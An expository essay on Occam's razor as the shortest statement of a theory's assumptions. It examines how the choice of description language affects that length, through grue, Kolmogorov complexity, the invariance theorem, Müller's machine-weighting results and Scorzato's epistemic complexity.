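# Occam's razor as the shortest statement of a theory's assumptions, and how the choice of language affects it

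## Why a theory's length depends on the language it is stated in

Occam's razor is the principle that, of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one should prefer the simpler. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, though the modern principle has little to do with him and the idea is much older. Aristotle preferred, other things being equal, the demonstration that starts from fewer postulates. Newton's first rule of reasoning, in Book III of the *Principia*, forbids superfluous causes. Lavoisier argued that if chemistry could do without phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning bodies gave off, then phlogiston almost certainly did not exist. Einstein said that science aims to cover as many facts as possible by deduction from as few hypotheses as possible.

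The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates two readings of Occam's razor that people often conflate. Newton and Lavoisier counted things in the world, so on their reading a theory is simpler if it posits fewer kinds of entity. Philosophers usually call this parsimony. Aristotle and Einstein counted statements, so on their reading a theory is simpler if its basic principles are fewer or shorter, which philosophers call elegance. The two can conflict. When astronomers posited Neptune, which nobody had yet seen, they added an entity to the solar system, but this let them explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics.

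If one theory posits everything its rival does and something more, the rival is more parsimonious. But usually each theory posits something the other lacks, so comparing them means counting kinds of things, and the count depends on how one classifies them. For example, it is unclear whether a new subatomic particle is a new kind if it is only a new arrangement of familiar sub-particles, or whether a new species of spider should weigh as much as a new kind of matter. The physicist Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, holds that any general definition of simplicity, including parsimony, becomes a measure on the theory's statements once it is made precise. The second reading at least seems to let one count the principles as written without first settling what the world contains.

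### What fit to the data leaves open

This dependence on language matters because evidence alone cannot determine which theory is best. *A simple model of scientific progress* (Scorzato, 2016) shows this by treating the collection of all experimental reports ever filed as a theory. The collection agrees with all the data, and it cannot contradict itself, since two reports with different dates or places never conflict. If fit were the only standard, no theory could be better, yet nobody would regard the collection as a valuable theory, because it makes no prediction about the next experiment.

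Requiring successful predictions helps less than one would hope. Scorzato imagines a professor with a patched-together theory that fits all the data so far but makes no prediction about an experiment due next month. The professor tells each of many students to add a different assumption to the theory, so that together their versions cover every possible outcome. One student's version is then bound to predict the result correctly, but that doesn't make it better than the others.

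The students were adding ad hoc assumptions, which serve only to reconcile a theory with a few particular observations. Enough of them can reconcile any theory with any result. They are easy to make, since anyone can explain away an unwelcome measurement by claiming that the instrument was faulty that day. Scorzato (2025) notes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that experimenters can check only a tiny fraction of the possible claims of this kind.

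Some well-fitting rivals are serious theories. Physicists compare theories of gravity within a common framework, the parametrised post-Newtonian formalism, and a class of theories in it agrees with the measurements as precisely as general relativity does. Physicists still regard general relativity as plainly better than most of them, so they must be relying on something besides fit.

### What to measure

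The natural thing for Occam's razor to measure is how much a theory assumes, not how complicated its consequences are. The world is complicated, so a theory that describes it well will have complicated consequences, which Scorzato considers desirable. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one short line, but three bodies that obey it can move so intricately that no simple general formula describes their paths. If we counted the complexity of those paths against the law, we would rate it lower the more it explained.

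"Assumptions" must be understood broadly here. Scorzato includes everything needed to derive the theory's results and compare them with experiment: the rules of logic, the mathematics, models of the measuring devices, approximations, background science, initial conditions, and the precision of the measurements. (Principles, postulates, axioms and hypotheses are other names for the same items.) Under a narrower definition, people could shorten a theory by moving part of its content into a category that isn't counted. The broad definition also counts the claim that the instrument was faulty on Tuesday, so a theory grows longer with each such rescue. Measuring assumptions is attractive because it could explain what is wrong with an ad hoc rescue even when the rescue succeeds.

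A description language is the vocabulary, grammar and rules in which someone writes a theory. A formulation is the theory's assumptions written out in one such language, and its length is the number of symbols in it. Occam's razor then becomes the rule that, among theories that fit equally well, we should prefer the one with the shortest formulation. We can apply this rule mechanically, but only if we know which language to use.

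### One law in two notations

Scorzato uses Gay-Lussac's law as a small example of a theory. The pressure P of a gas in a container of fixed volume is proportional to its temperature T, so P = cT, where c is a constant. This equation has four symbols if T is in kelvin. To make the same predictions, physicists who had only the Celsius scale and wrote temperature as t would have to write P = c(t + 273.15), which has thirteen symbols.

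It would be hasty to conclude that the Celsius language is the worse one. Give both communities a second thing to state, the temperature at which water freezes:

| | Kelvin language | Celsius language |
|---|---|---|
| Gas at fixed volume | P = cT (4 symbols) | P = c(t + 273.15) (13 symbols) |
| Freezing point of water | T = 273.15 (8 symbols) | t = 0 (3 symbols) |

Each language allows short statements where its vocabulary happens to suit the subject. The Celsius community could define T = t + 273.15 and then write the gas law in four symbols, as everyone else does. But the definition takes ten symbols, so the total is fourteen, one more than before. Abbreviations save symbols when people use them often, and an abbreviation used once makes the statement longer only if the definition is counted.

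Physics has many useful abbreviations. The Physics Hypertextbook's *Maxwell's Equations* states the theory of electricity and magnetism as four laws, then as two equations in tensor notation. The second version has fewer equations because a single symbol, F, represents both the electric and magnetic fields as one matrix. Both versions make the same predictions.

Physicists consider □Ψ = −m²Ψ one of the simplest equations there are, but *The Rubber band and the Ruler* (2016), a conference paper that touches on how people find laws in data, points out that an outsider might read it as "square fork = - m two fork". The box alone stands for a second derivative in time minus second derivatives in each of the three directions of space. Physicists learn to use that symbol through years of training, which the equation's character count doesn't include.

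### The trivialisation argument

In the examples so far, changing the language has lengthened or shortened a formulation by only a few symbols. A general argument, which Scorzato calls the trivialization argument, shows that there is no limit to how much a change of language can shorten a formulation.

1. Write out all the assumptions of some theory in a language L, as compactly as anyone knows how. The result is a long string of symbols.
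2. Define a new language L′ that is identical to L except for one extra character, Σ, which stands for the entire string.
3. State the theory in L′. The statement is "Σ", and its length is one.
4. Notice that the first three steps used no fact about the theory in question. Every theory therefore has length one in some language.

On logical grounds, Scorzato sides with the defender of L′, who holds that the definition of Σ does not add to the length of a theory stated in L′. Most people object that Σ needs a definition, and that the definition is as long as the string Σ replaced, as it was for the Celsius community. The defender can answer that the definition belongs in a translation manual for speakers of L. A native speaker of L′ needs no definition of Σ, just as an English speaker learns "green" without a formula. Every language has terms that its speakers do not define, and the defender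 can ask why those of L should be privileged over Σ. Scorzato notes that the old symbols can be added to the new language to recover the original formulation, but because they serve only for translation, they add nothing to the assumptions in their most concise form.

Scorzato concedes that nobody can deduce anything interesting from a bare Σ, but the measure still fails because all the results could be implicit in the interpretation of Σ. A person who could measure Σ in the laboratory would then have the theory's whole empirical content. Measuring it would presumably be very difficult, but difficult measurements are common in physics, and Scorzato doubts that translating such a symbol is any harder than building the Large Hadron Collider and interpreting its collisions.

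A theory can also be shortened to a single equation, which looks more like physics than a single symbol does. Scorzato first writes every assumption as an equation. A statement, including an inequality, becomes an equation by setting to 0 a quantity that is 0 if the statement is true and nonzero if it is false. Scorzato then moves every term of every equation to the left-hand side and uses Ξ to denote everything there, so the whole theory reads Ξ = 0. This Ξ formulation is three symbols long, counting the equals sign and the zero.

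Richard Feynman had used the same trick in the second volume of his *Lectures on Physics*. A contributor to Agent Smith's *Theory Of Everything (ToE)*, a discussion thread on the website Physics Forums, quotes the passage at length. Feynman writes that all the laws of physics fit into one equation, U = 0, where U is the "unworldliness" of a situation. He rewrites F = ma as F − ma = 0 and squares the left-hand side to get U₁ = (F − ma)². Gauss's law for the electric field gives U₂ = (∇·E − ρ/ε₀)² in the same way. U is the sum of these squares for every law. A sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero, so U = 0 holds exactly when all the laws hold.

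Feynman judged that a notation which "just hides the complexity in the definitions of symbols" is a trick and not real simplicity. Hardly anyone would disagree, but it is hard to find the rule behind the verdict. The box in □Ψ = −m²Ψ and the tensor F also hide complexity in their definitions, and physicists count both as improvements. A physicist may answer that F brings out a real symmetry between electricity and magnetism, while U brings out nothing. That seems right, but counting symbols does not capture the difference. Feynman adds that unwrapping U brings one back to where one started, but this counts against U only if there is more reason to treat the unwrapped language as the proper one.

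Scorzato applies the trick to the best physics available, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. The Standard Model agrees with experiment remarkably well, but physicists still want to improve on it because it has about thirty free parameters that only experiment can fix and because it lacks an elegant unification with general relativity. If all the equations of both theories are combined into one Ξ, both complaints disappear, because the result is a single law with no visible parameters.

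Scorzato also gives a version in which Ξ is one ordinary number. Since physicists know each equation only to a finite precision, say p decimal places, one can drop the later digits and write the values one after another. With p = 3, the values 0.120 and 0.407 become 0.120407. This keeps every value separate, whereas Feynman's U combines all the mismatches into one total, so a non-zero result does not show which law has failed.

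Counting something other than length does not help. The theory now has exactly one hypothesis, Ξ = 0. Counting kinds of entity to measure parsimony also gives one, because the language merges all the theory's former kinds into a single kind. A critic who wants to penalise ad hoc assumptions can no longer identify them, because a single hypothesis does not separate them from the rest of the theory.

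If each theory is stated in the language that suits it best, all theories tie at one symbol, including the pile of experimental reports. If they are all stated in one common language, their lengths differ again, but whoever chooses the language can choose the winner, since L′ gives the chosen theory a length of one and leaves its rivals as long as they were. Scorzato distinguishes this problem from the harmless fact that an awkward language produces awkward formulations. A measure of simplicity can depend somewhat on language, but it fails if every theory can reach the minimum length in some language.

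### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a simple version of the same difficulty, most famously in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given a future date t, an object is grue if it is green and first observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is green and was first observed before t, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well. Under the first hypothesis, emeralds first observed after t will be green, and under the second they will be blue. Goodman asked why everybody treats the first as a legitimate extrapolation and dismisses the second. He distinguished this from David Hume's older problem of what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past, which he accepted has no solution.

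A word count favours the green hypothesis in English, but it would favour the grue hypothesis in a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen". In English, "all emeralds are green" takes four words. Without the word "grue", the grue hypothesis takes twelve, because it must be stated as "all emeralds are green if first observed before t and blue otherwise". In the other language, a bleen thing is blue if first observed before t and green otherwise. Its speakers would need only four words to say "all emeralds are grue", but twelve to state the green hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue if first observed before t and bleen otherwise". They would have to mention t to define "green", just as we do to define "grue".

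Curve fitting gives the same result with numbers in place of colours. Suppose three measurements give the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The straight line y = x passes through all of them, and so does the cubic y = (x − 2)³ + 2. At x = 4 the line predicts 4 and the cubic predicts 10. The line takes three symbols and the cubic ten, but these lengths are reversed if the equations are written in terms of u = (x − 2)³ + 2 instead of x. The cubic is then y = u, and the line is y = ∛(u − 2) + 2.

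Grue shortens a statement the same way Σ does, by moving the complexity into the definition of a new word. But grue replaces only one awkward clause, while Σ replaces a whole theory, and grue's definition is short enough for anyone to grasp. Goodman's example also shows that the choice of language affects more than style, since people who trusted the grue language would expect blue emeralds. It is disputed whether an instrument could detect grue as directly as a colorimeter detects green, and one of the proposed solutions depends on the answer.

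Nobody seriously proposes using "grue" in mineralogy or Ξ in physics, so practically everyone believes that something disqualifies these languages, but philosophers and mathematicians disagree about what it is. One school fixes a single universal programming language in advance and measures every theory in it, which is the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. Scorzato admits every language but accepts a reformulation only if it preserves what people can measure. He takes the shortest formulation that remains and calls the result epistemic complexity. David Lewis encountered the trick as a made-up predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the theory is true, and he wanted to restrict the vocabulary itself. Each of them has to explain which languages may count when one measures a theory, and why.

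## The view that one fixed universal language is enough

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring complexity by the length of computer programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, counts them as the three founders of algorithmic information theory. On their view, one fixes a programming language before looking at any theory, writes every theory in it, and counts the bits. Another language would give different lengths, but they answer this objection with a theorem that switching from one universal language to another changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the theory is.

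### Theories as programs

Scientists can only test a theory if they can all calculate the same predictions from it. Leuenberger (2025) therefore argues in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology* that it should be possible to turn a theory into instructions that anyone can follow. Computer scientists accept that for any such instructions, there is a machine that can carry them out (the Church–Turing thesis). They also know how to build a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine given the right program. The language of a universal machine can therefore express every theory whose predictions scientists can calculate.

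The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal reference machine U print x and stop. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because strings of that length far outnumber the programs that are much shorter. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

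Fixing the machine U first blocks the trivialisation argument. Neither Σ nor any language containing it is built into U, so a program that uses Σ must define it in full.

### From length to probability

Solomonoff turned these lengths into probabilities. Suppose someone feeds U a series of coin tosses as its program. The chance that the first n tosses match a particular n-bit program is 2^−n, so each such program gets the weight 2^−n. Modern definitions require that no program be the opening part of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. Before any evidence, a 300-bit theory is therefore 2^200 (about 10^60) times as probable as a 500-bit theory.

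In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, Marcus Hutter notes that any decreasing function of complexity would express a preference for short theories, and that 2^−K is one example. The coin tosses make 2^−n a natural choice. They also give each string a total probability, the sum of the weights of all programs that print it, and this total equals 2^−K up to a constant factor.

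Few theories predict their data exactly, so in practice one uses a two-part code. One part states the theory T, and the other states the data D with the theory's help. The best theory is the one that makes the sum smallest:

L(T) + L(D | T)

In *Meaningful Information*, Paul Vitányi applies the same idea to machines. One part describes a machine, and the other is the program from which that machine reconstructs the data. The shortest such pair is about as long as the shortest single program. If T gives the data a probability P(D | T), an efficient code needs about −log₂ P(D | T) bits for them. Minimizing L(T) plus this length is the same as maximizing 2^−L(T) × P(D | T), which by Bayes's rule is proportional to the theory's probability after the evidence.

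Suppose a laboratory has filed 1,000 readings of 20 bits each. A theory that just lists the readings is 20,000 bits long. A 300-bit law that predicts each reading except for five bits of noise takes 300 + 5,000 = 5,300 bits, including the noise. Anyone who rescues the law by calling one reading faulty has to specify which of the 1,000 it was, which takes about ten bits, and then give that reading in full. A measure of simplicity should favor the law over the list and penalize every ad hoc assumption. Counting bits does both without anyone having to decide which assumptions are ad hoc.

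The weights also work well for prediction. Suppose a forecaster takes a weighted average of the forecasts of all the hypotheses in some pool, and shifts weight towards those that do well. A forecast's loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened, so a fifty-fifty forecast has a loss of one bit. Sterkenburg proves that the forecaster's total loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis in the pool by more than −log₂ of the hypothesis's starting weight. If the truth is a 300-bit theory with starting weight 2^−300, the forecaster's total loss is at most 300 bits more than the theory's, over any amount of data.

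### The invariance theorem

All of this depends on U. The theorem that limits the dependence has a short proof.

1. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since V can imitate U, there is a program for V, called an interpreter, that makes V treat whatever follows it as a program for U. Let its length be c bits.
2. Take the shortest program that prints x on U. It has K_U(x) bits.
3. Put the interpreter in front of it. The result is a program for V that prints x, and it has K_U(x) + c bits.
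4. The shortest program for x on V cannot be longer than this one, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.
5. U can imitate V as well, so the same argument works in the other direction. If c now stands for the longer of the two interpreters, K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c.

The choice of interpreter does not depend on the string x, so the same constant c works for all strings. Similarly, the Celsius community adds the length of its definition of T only once, however many of the kelvin community's laws it then copies.

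Chaitin concluded that the choice of universal machine matters little. He writes in *From Philosophy to Program Size* that "any such universal U will do", because one machine can imitate another by adding only a fixed number of bits to each program. He picked one that runs on a version of the programming language LISP. His view is reasonable for long strings. If two machines differ by at most 1,000 bits and a string's complexity is ten million bits, the choice of machine changes the figure by at most 0.01 per cent.

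### Theories shorter than the interpreter

Occam's razor compares theories, so what matters is whether their order survives a change of machine. Let theory A have a bits on U and theory B have b bits, with A the shorter. On V, A has at most a + c bits and B has at least b − c. A is certain to stay shorter if a + c < b − c, which means

b − a > 2c

The gap between the theories must exceed twice the length of the interpreter. Here is what happens to a theory of 300 bits and a theory of 500 bits, for three values of c:

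| Interpreter | Theory A on the other machine | Theory B on the other machine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 250 to 350 bits | 450 to 550 bits | A is shorter |
| 100 bits | 200 to 400 bits | 400 to 600 bits | a tie is possible |
| 1,000 bits | up to 1,300 bits | up to 1,500 bits | open |

If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the theorem does not rule out that B is far shorter than A on the other machine. The 300-bit theory would be guaranteed to remain shorter only than rivals of more than 2,300 bits. Odds of 10^60 to one in favour of A on one machine could become long odds against it on another.

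Interpreters of that size are plausible. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin works out constants for his own LISP machine, including 56 bits to join two programs so that the machine prints both results, and 140 bits for a routine that reads a string in which every bit appears twice. An interpreter for a whole language has to do more than either of these. Tim Tyler argues in an undated essay, *The One True Razor*, that the interpreter's size is harmless if the things being compared are much larger, but that scientific theories are often quite small.

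A defender can reply that c is only an upper bound. If V has no built-in arithmetic, both theories have to supply it, so both grow by about the same amount and the shorter one stays shorter. This probably holds for many pairs of theories. But the reply fails when the theories draw on different resources. If only one needs tensors, for example, a machine with tensors built in shortens only that one. Physicists disagree about simplicity in such cases, and the theorem doesn't settle which theory is simpler.

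More data would not help either. Sterkenburg points out that for two fixed machines and a growing sequence, the difference in complexity per bit eventually disappears, but if one fixes the sequence and then picks the machines, the difference between the two complexities "can be literally anything". Comparing two given theories is the second case. Occam's razor is meant for theories that fit equally well, so the data parts of their codes stay equally long as the readings come in. Their codes differ only in the 300 bits and the 500 bits, which do not grow.

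Solomonoff's supporters also answer that people with different machines will agree in the long run. If the data come from a computable law, every universal prior eventually leads to the right probabilities. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth accepts this but shows that it conflicts with their standard reply to another problem. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because nobody can tell whether a shorter program that is still running will one day stop and print the right string. Supporters reply that a computable approximation is good enough. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal, so they cannot rely on both approximation and eventual agreement.

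Sterkenburg doubts that this success in prediction supports Occam's razor. His proof of the forecaster's guarantee requires every hypothesis to have some positive weight, but it does not require shorter hypotheses to have more. He also shows that the priors obtained from all universal machines are the same as those obtained from all computable weightings of the hypotheses. If so, choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior, and fixing a machine builds in a judgement about which theories are plausible without justifying it.

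Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tried more than one measure of complexity on small neural networks in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They set each network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Every function assigned yes or no to each of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs, so they could write it as a 128-bit string. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they used the Lempel-Ziv method, which compresses a string by exploiting repeated stretches. With standard settings, the probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity K rose, roughly as 2^−K. They report that other complexity measures give similar results. The invariance theorem does not guarantee this agreement, because it allows complexities in two languages to differ by the length of an interpreter, and most interpreters are longer than 128 bits. The finding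 is limited to these networks and these measures, and Sterkenburg warns against reading it as evidence for one universal kind of simplicity.

### Choosing the best machine for each string

If no single machine has a special claim, one might take the minimum over all of them and give each theory its shortest length on any universal machine. This fails at once. The mathematician Markus Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a string s of a million random bits and an ordinary universal machine, U_nice. He then defines a machine U_bad as follows:

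- If the input is 0, U_bad prints s.
- If the input is 1 followed by some program, U_bad runs that program as U_nice would.

U_bad is universal, because it can do everything U_nice can with one extra bit. Yet it prints s from a single bit. The probability of s is about 2^−1,000,000 on U_nice and at least one half on U_bad. The same construction works for any other string, so the minimum over all universal machines is one bit for every string. This is the trivialisation argument again, with the digit 0 in place of Σ. It is consistent with the invariance theorem, because U_nice needs an interpreter of about a million bits to imitate U_bad, so c is about a million.

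Adding the length of a machine's description to the length of the program still leaves a choice of language, because the description must be written in one. Let B be the base machine, whose language is used to describe the others. The total length for a string x using a machine V is then the length of B's interpreter for V plus K_V(x). The interpreter and the program together form a program for B that prints x, so this total can never be less than K_B(x). If V is B itself, no interpreter is needed and the total is exactly K_B(x). The minimum over all machines is therefore K_B(x), the same as if one had used B from the start. For example, U_bad contains the whole of s, so using it adds a million bits when U_nice is the base, but it adds nothing when U_bad is the base.

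Scorzato's measure also takes a minimum, but over formulations that preserve what people can measure, a condition which has no counterpart for bare strings.

### The search for a natural machine

Almost everyone would call U_nice a more natural machine than U_bad. If someone could state the reason in general terms, the choice of machine would no longer be arbitrary.

Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, explains why it is hard to settle on one measure of simplicity. The first choice is what to measure about a program, since running time, or some mixture of time and length, is as defensible as length alone. The second is which machine to use. Program length would be meaningful within a family of machines that can simulate one another with little overhead, but someone has to choose the family. Choosing the simplest machines requires another measure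 of simplicity, which must itself be chosen. The family could be chosen on some other ground, but that ground would then matter at least as much as Occam's razor.

One candidate for the fixed language is physics, in which case the simplest program could be the one that a physical system can run with the least energy. Goertzel considers this useful once one has accepted a theory of physics, but physicists presumably chose that theory partly because it was simple. Tyler adds that a physical computer can determine the result of a gold atom hitting a lead crystal by carrying out the collision, while an abstract machine needs a program that contains all the relevant constants of nature. The two can give very different complexities for the same event, and it is unclear which to trust.

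Goertzel prefers to start from the reasoner. His principle, which he calls the Meta-Razor, is that an intelligent system should model the world so that some comprehensible measure of simplicity applies to it. He admits that different systems may then use different measures, and that their ratings of the same hypotheses may not be comparable. He also suggests using several measures together and keeping a hypothesis unless some rival does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. If the 300-bit theory is shorter on one machine and its rival is shorter on another, this cautious rule keeps both and leaves open which to prefer.

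Müller tried to derive a weighting from the machines themselves. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, whereas U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad. He suspected that this pattern holds generally, so that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate. To test this, he defined a random walk that can start at any universal machine. At each step, a coin toss chooses the machine's first input bit. After reading that bit, the machine treats the rest of the input exactly as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that other machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one.

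If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares would be natural weights. U_bad would get very little weight, since a walk at U_nice would need a million lucky tosses to reach it. One could then define a string's probability as the weighted average over all machines, without having to choose one.

Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads the next i bits. If they are all zeros, it behaves from then on like an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the series. Each machine is universal because a run of zeros makes it behave like an ordinary one. The chance of such a run halves with each machine, so the walk moves from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on.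 The chance that it moves along the series for ever is the product of these probabilities, about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of never returning. Since every universal machine can reach every other, this makes the long-run share of each of them zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

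The walk does settle on some smaller families of machines. One such family contains only machines that return to a given base machine whenever a chosen reset word, such as a particular string of ten bits, appears in the input. From any machine in the family, the next ten tosses have at least a one in 1,024 chance of leading back to the base, so the walk keeps returning there. But somebody has to choose the word and the base machine. Müller also shows that a family on which the walk settles is never the only one. Scrambling the outputs of all its machines with one reversible, computable rule produces another, and the probabilities of the strings are scrambled in the same way. If the rule swaps a million zeros with a particular random string, the random string gets the probability that the zeros had.

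Müller draws a wider conclusion from this: "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". His example is a box of gas. To assign a complexity to its state, one must first encode the state as a string, and the particles' positions may be listed before or after their velocities. Any two such encodings differ by a scrambling rule of the kind just described, so even a perfect measure of complexity for strings would not determine the complexity of the gas.

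The wider conclusion is less certain than the theorems. It holds for any method that treats all encodings alike, since such a method cannot distinguish them. Someone with independent grounds for preferring one encoding could avoid this conclusion, but those grounds would have to come from outside the theory of computation. Müller's later paper *Law without law* (2017) uses no such grounds and instead fixes an arbitrary universal machine, relying on the constant to keep the differences small.

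### What holds in every language

One result in favour of short theories does not depend on a reference machine. Suppose that the rival hypotheses exclude one another and that only finitely many have any given length. The second assumption holds in every language with a finite stock of symbols. Ten symbols, for instance, allow at most 10^n sentences of length n. Suppose also that each hypothesis has a probability, chosen in any way that makes the total 1.

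At most 1,000 hypotheses can then have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, or the total would exceed 1. Every hypothesis longer than the longest of these has a probability below 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any smaller threshold, so probability must tend to zero as length grows. This holds whichever language the person used and whatever they believed, so in this sense everyone who assigns probabilities to infinitely many hypotheses ends up favouring short ones.

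But we cannot use the argument to rank two given theories. It guarantees that probabilities stay small beyond some length, but it puts no limit on that length. Someone could give the 300-bit theory a probability of one in a million and the 500-bit theory a probability of one half, spread the rest over everything else, and still satisfy the result. Speakers of the green language and speakers of the grue language can both satisfy it and still expect emeralds of different colours.

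The argument also hardly depends on length, since it works for any way of sorting hypotheses into numbered classes of finite size. Suppose we keep the usual order for theories of more than a million bits but reverse it for all the others, so that the longest of those count as the simplest. The proof still works, although this order is the opposite of ours for every theory that anyone has ever written down. Defending Occam's razor for actual theories requires a more specific notion of simplicity, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly offers one that does not rely on description length.

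### A recent proof of Occam's razor

Leuenberger wants to prove Occam's razor "beyond a reasonable doubt", and his argument is stronger than the one about probabilities tending to zero, because it yields odds between two particular predictions. He imagines an election in which the voters are all the programs of some great length n that reproduce the observations so far, and each votes for whatever it prints next. The prediction with the shortest program wins, even though only long programs vote.

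The reason is that a shorter program can be padded to n bits in more ways. Let n be 10,000. Suppose that the shortest program for the past observations followed by prediction a has 300 bits, and that the shortest one for the same observations followed by b has 330. Adding about 9,700 bits that have no effect turns the 300-bit program into a voter, and there are about 2^9,700 ways to do this. For b there are only about 2^9,670. (Some bits must mark where the program ends, but this reduces both counts by the same factor.) Leuenberger proves that, up to a constant factor, these padded programs account for all the votes. So a gets about 2^30, or a billion, times as many votes as b.

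The 300 and the 330 are Kolmogorov complexities, so they depend on a reference machine. Leuenberger chooses the untyped lambda calculus, a formal language with a single operation that amounts to cutting and pasting. For the technical work he uses John Tromp's binary version. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* recounts that Tromp designed it in response to Chaitin, who had called the pure lambda calculus elegant but too slow to use.

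Leuenberger answers two objections that this choice is circular. The first is that picking the simplest language already requires a measure of simplicity. He replies that common sense is enough, since any formal measure must agree with common sense to deserve the name. The second is that preferring a simple reference language is itself an application of Occam's razor. He replies that he prefers a simple language because it is more reliable. In a language with large libraries, a complicated model could have short source code that doesn't reflect its complexity.

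Few people would choose U_bad over the lambda calculus, and the appeal to common sense is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement that the proof was supposed to support. The point about reliability relies on the same judgement, because one can say that a library makes a model look simpler than it is only if one already knows the model's true complexity. Someone who starts from the library's language would say that the lambda calculus makes a simple model look long.

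His theorem also includes a constant. The exact odds are 2 raised to the gap between the complexities plus or minus a fixed number of bits, and he expects such constants to run into the hundreds, enough to outweigh a gap of 30 bits. To remove the constant, he assumes that the unknown deviation has the same probability distribution for a as for b, on the grounds that anything else would be unfair to one of them. The expected deviations then cancel. But a machine like U_bad shortens the description of one string by a million bits and leaves the rest unchanged. Assuming equal distributions for all predictions therefore means assuming that the machine is not biased towards any of them, which a critic of the chosen machine disputes.

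Leuenberger considers a case in which each deviation is equally likely to be 100 bits up or 100 bits down. There is then a 25 per cent chance that both deviations favour b, giving it 2^170 times as many votes as a, although its shortest program is 30 bits longer. He answers that a and b are not the only possible predictions, so b need not be probable even then. That is true, but b would still have far more votes than a, and the question was which of those two to prefer.

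If an equally simple language needed a long interpreter, Leuenberger would treat the difference as one more deviation to ignore. The proof therefore still depends on the choice of language, though it replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a sensible convention. Leuenberger also recommends that physicists calculate and report how many bits their models contain, which they could do under any agreed convention. A gap of many thousands of bits would remain under most other sensible languages, but a gap of 30 bits, which he converts into odds of a billion to one, might disappear after a single change of language.

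## The view that complexity is the shortest of all equivalent formulations

Scorzato lets each theory use whichever language gives it the shortest formulation, rather than looking for one right language for all theories. He calls the length of that formulation the theory's epistemic complexity. Without some restriction, this length would be one symbol for every theory, just as the minimum over all universal machines was one bit for every string. He therefore counts a rewriting as the same theory only if it preserves what people can measure, how precisely they can measure it, and what they can prove. To state this condition exactly, he first has to define what a theory consists of.

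### The parts of a theory

In 2016 he described a theory T as a set of four things, {P, R, B, L}:

- P is the list of assumptions, in the broad sense that includes logic, mathematics and models of the instruments.
- R is the set of results that people have deduced from P.
- B is the set of basic measurable quantities, which the assumptions name as directly measurable.
- L is the language in which people state all of this.

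Only P counts towards the theory's length. The results have their own entry because proving a theorem can take an original idea, and a new theorem can give the theory new consequences to test. But P contains everything needed to check a proof once someone has found it. Anyone who can also recognise the basic measurable quantities can compare the results with experiments.

B only has to include enough of what is measurable to define the rest using the theory's own laws. In Gay-Lussac's law, for example, pressure and temperature can be basic, and dividing one by the other gives the constant c. Scorzato reduces the list further. If the assumptions include a model of the thermometer, any single reference temperature can be basic, and the theory then defines how to measure every other temperature.

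A theory may also use quantities that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and these often make it shorter. Werner Heisenberg wanted a physics built from measurable quantities alone, but nobody has achieved it. Scorzato requires only that the assumptions mention enough measurable quantities to connect the theory with experiments.

Some earlier philosophers, notably Rudolf Carnap, hoped that all theories could share observation terms that did not depend on any theory. Scorzato agrees with their critics that no such terms exist. Each theory has its own basic measurable quantities and can only assume that different observers will read them the same way. No definition can guarantee that two people see the same digit on a display. If observers often disagree, the theory's predictions will often fail, which counts against its accuracy. The theory's assumptions also include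 the precision of each basic quantity.

The one general condition on B is that a single direct measurement must report one central value with one unbroken range around it. For example, a thermometer reading may lie between 30.1 and 30.2 °C. But if yesterday's log lists a single reading as "either 29.31 ± 0.01 °C or 32.05 ± 0.01 °C", we conclude that somebody made a mistake. Scorzato treats this condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a quantity can satisfy it without being one we would intuitively call directly measurable.

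### When two formulations state the same theory

Two formulations of one theory must be logically equivalent, meaning that one can translate between them in a way that preserves their logical structure and turns every theorem of one into a theorem of the other. Scorzato has in mind a strict version called bi-interpretability, in which translating a statement there and back returns, in effect, the original statement. He adds that a stricter or looser version would work equally well, because no purely logical condition can exclude Σ or Ξ, whose defenders can always supply the translation.

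The formulations must also be empirically equivalent. Each measurable quantity in one must correspond to exactly one in the other, and any experiment that measures a quantity must also measure its counterpart, with the same outcome and precision. The formulations may still differ in which of these quantities they treat as basic.

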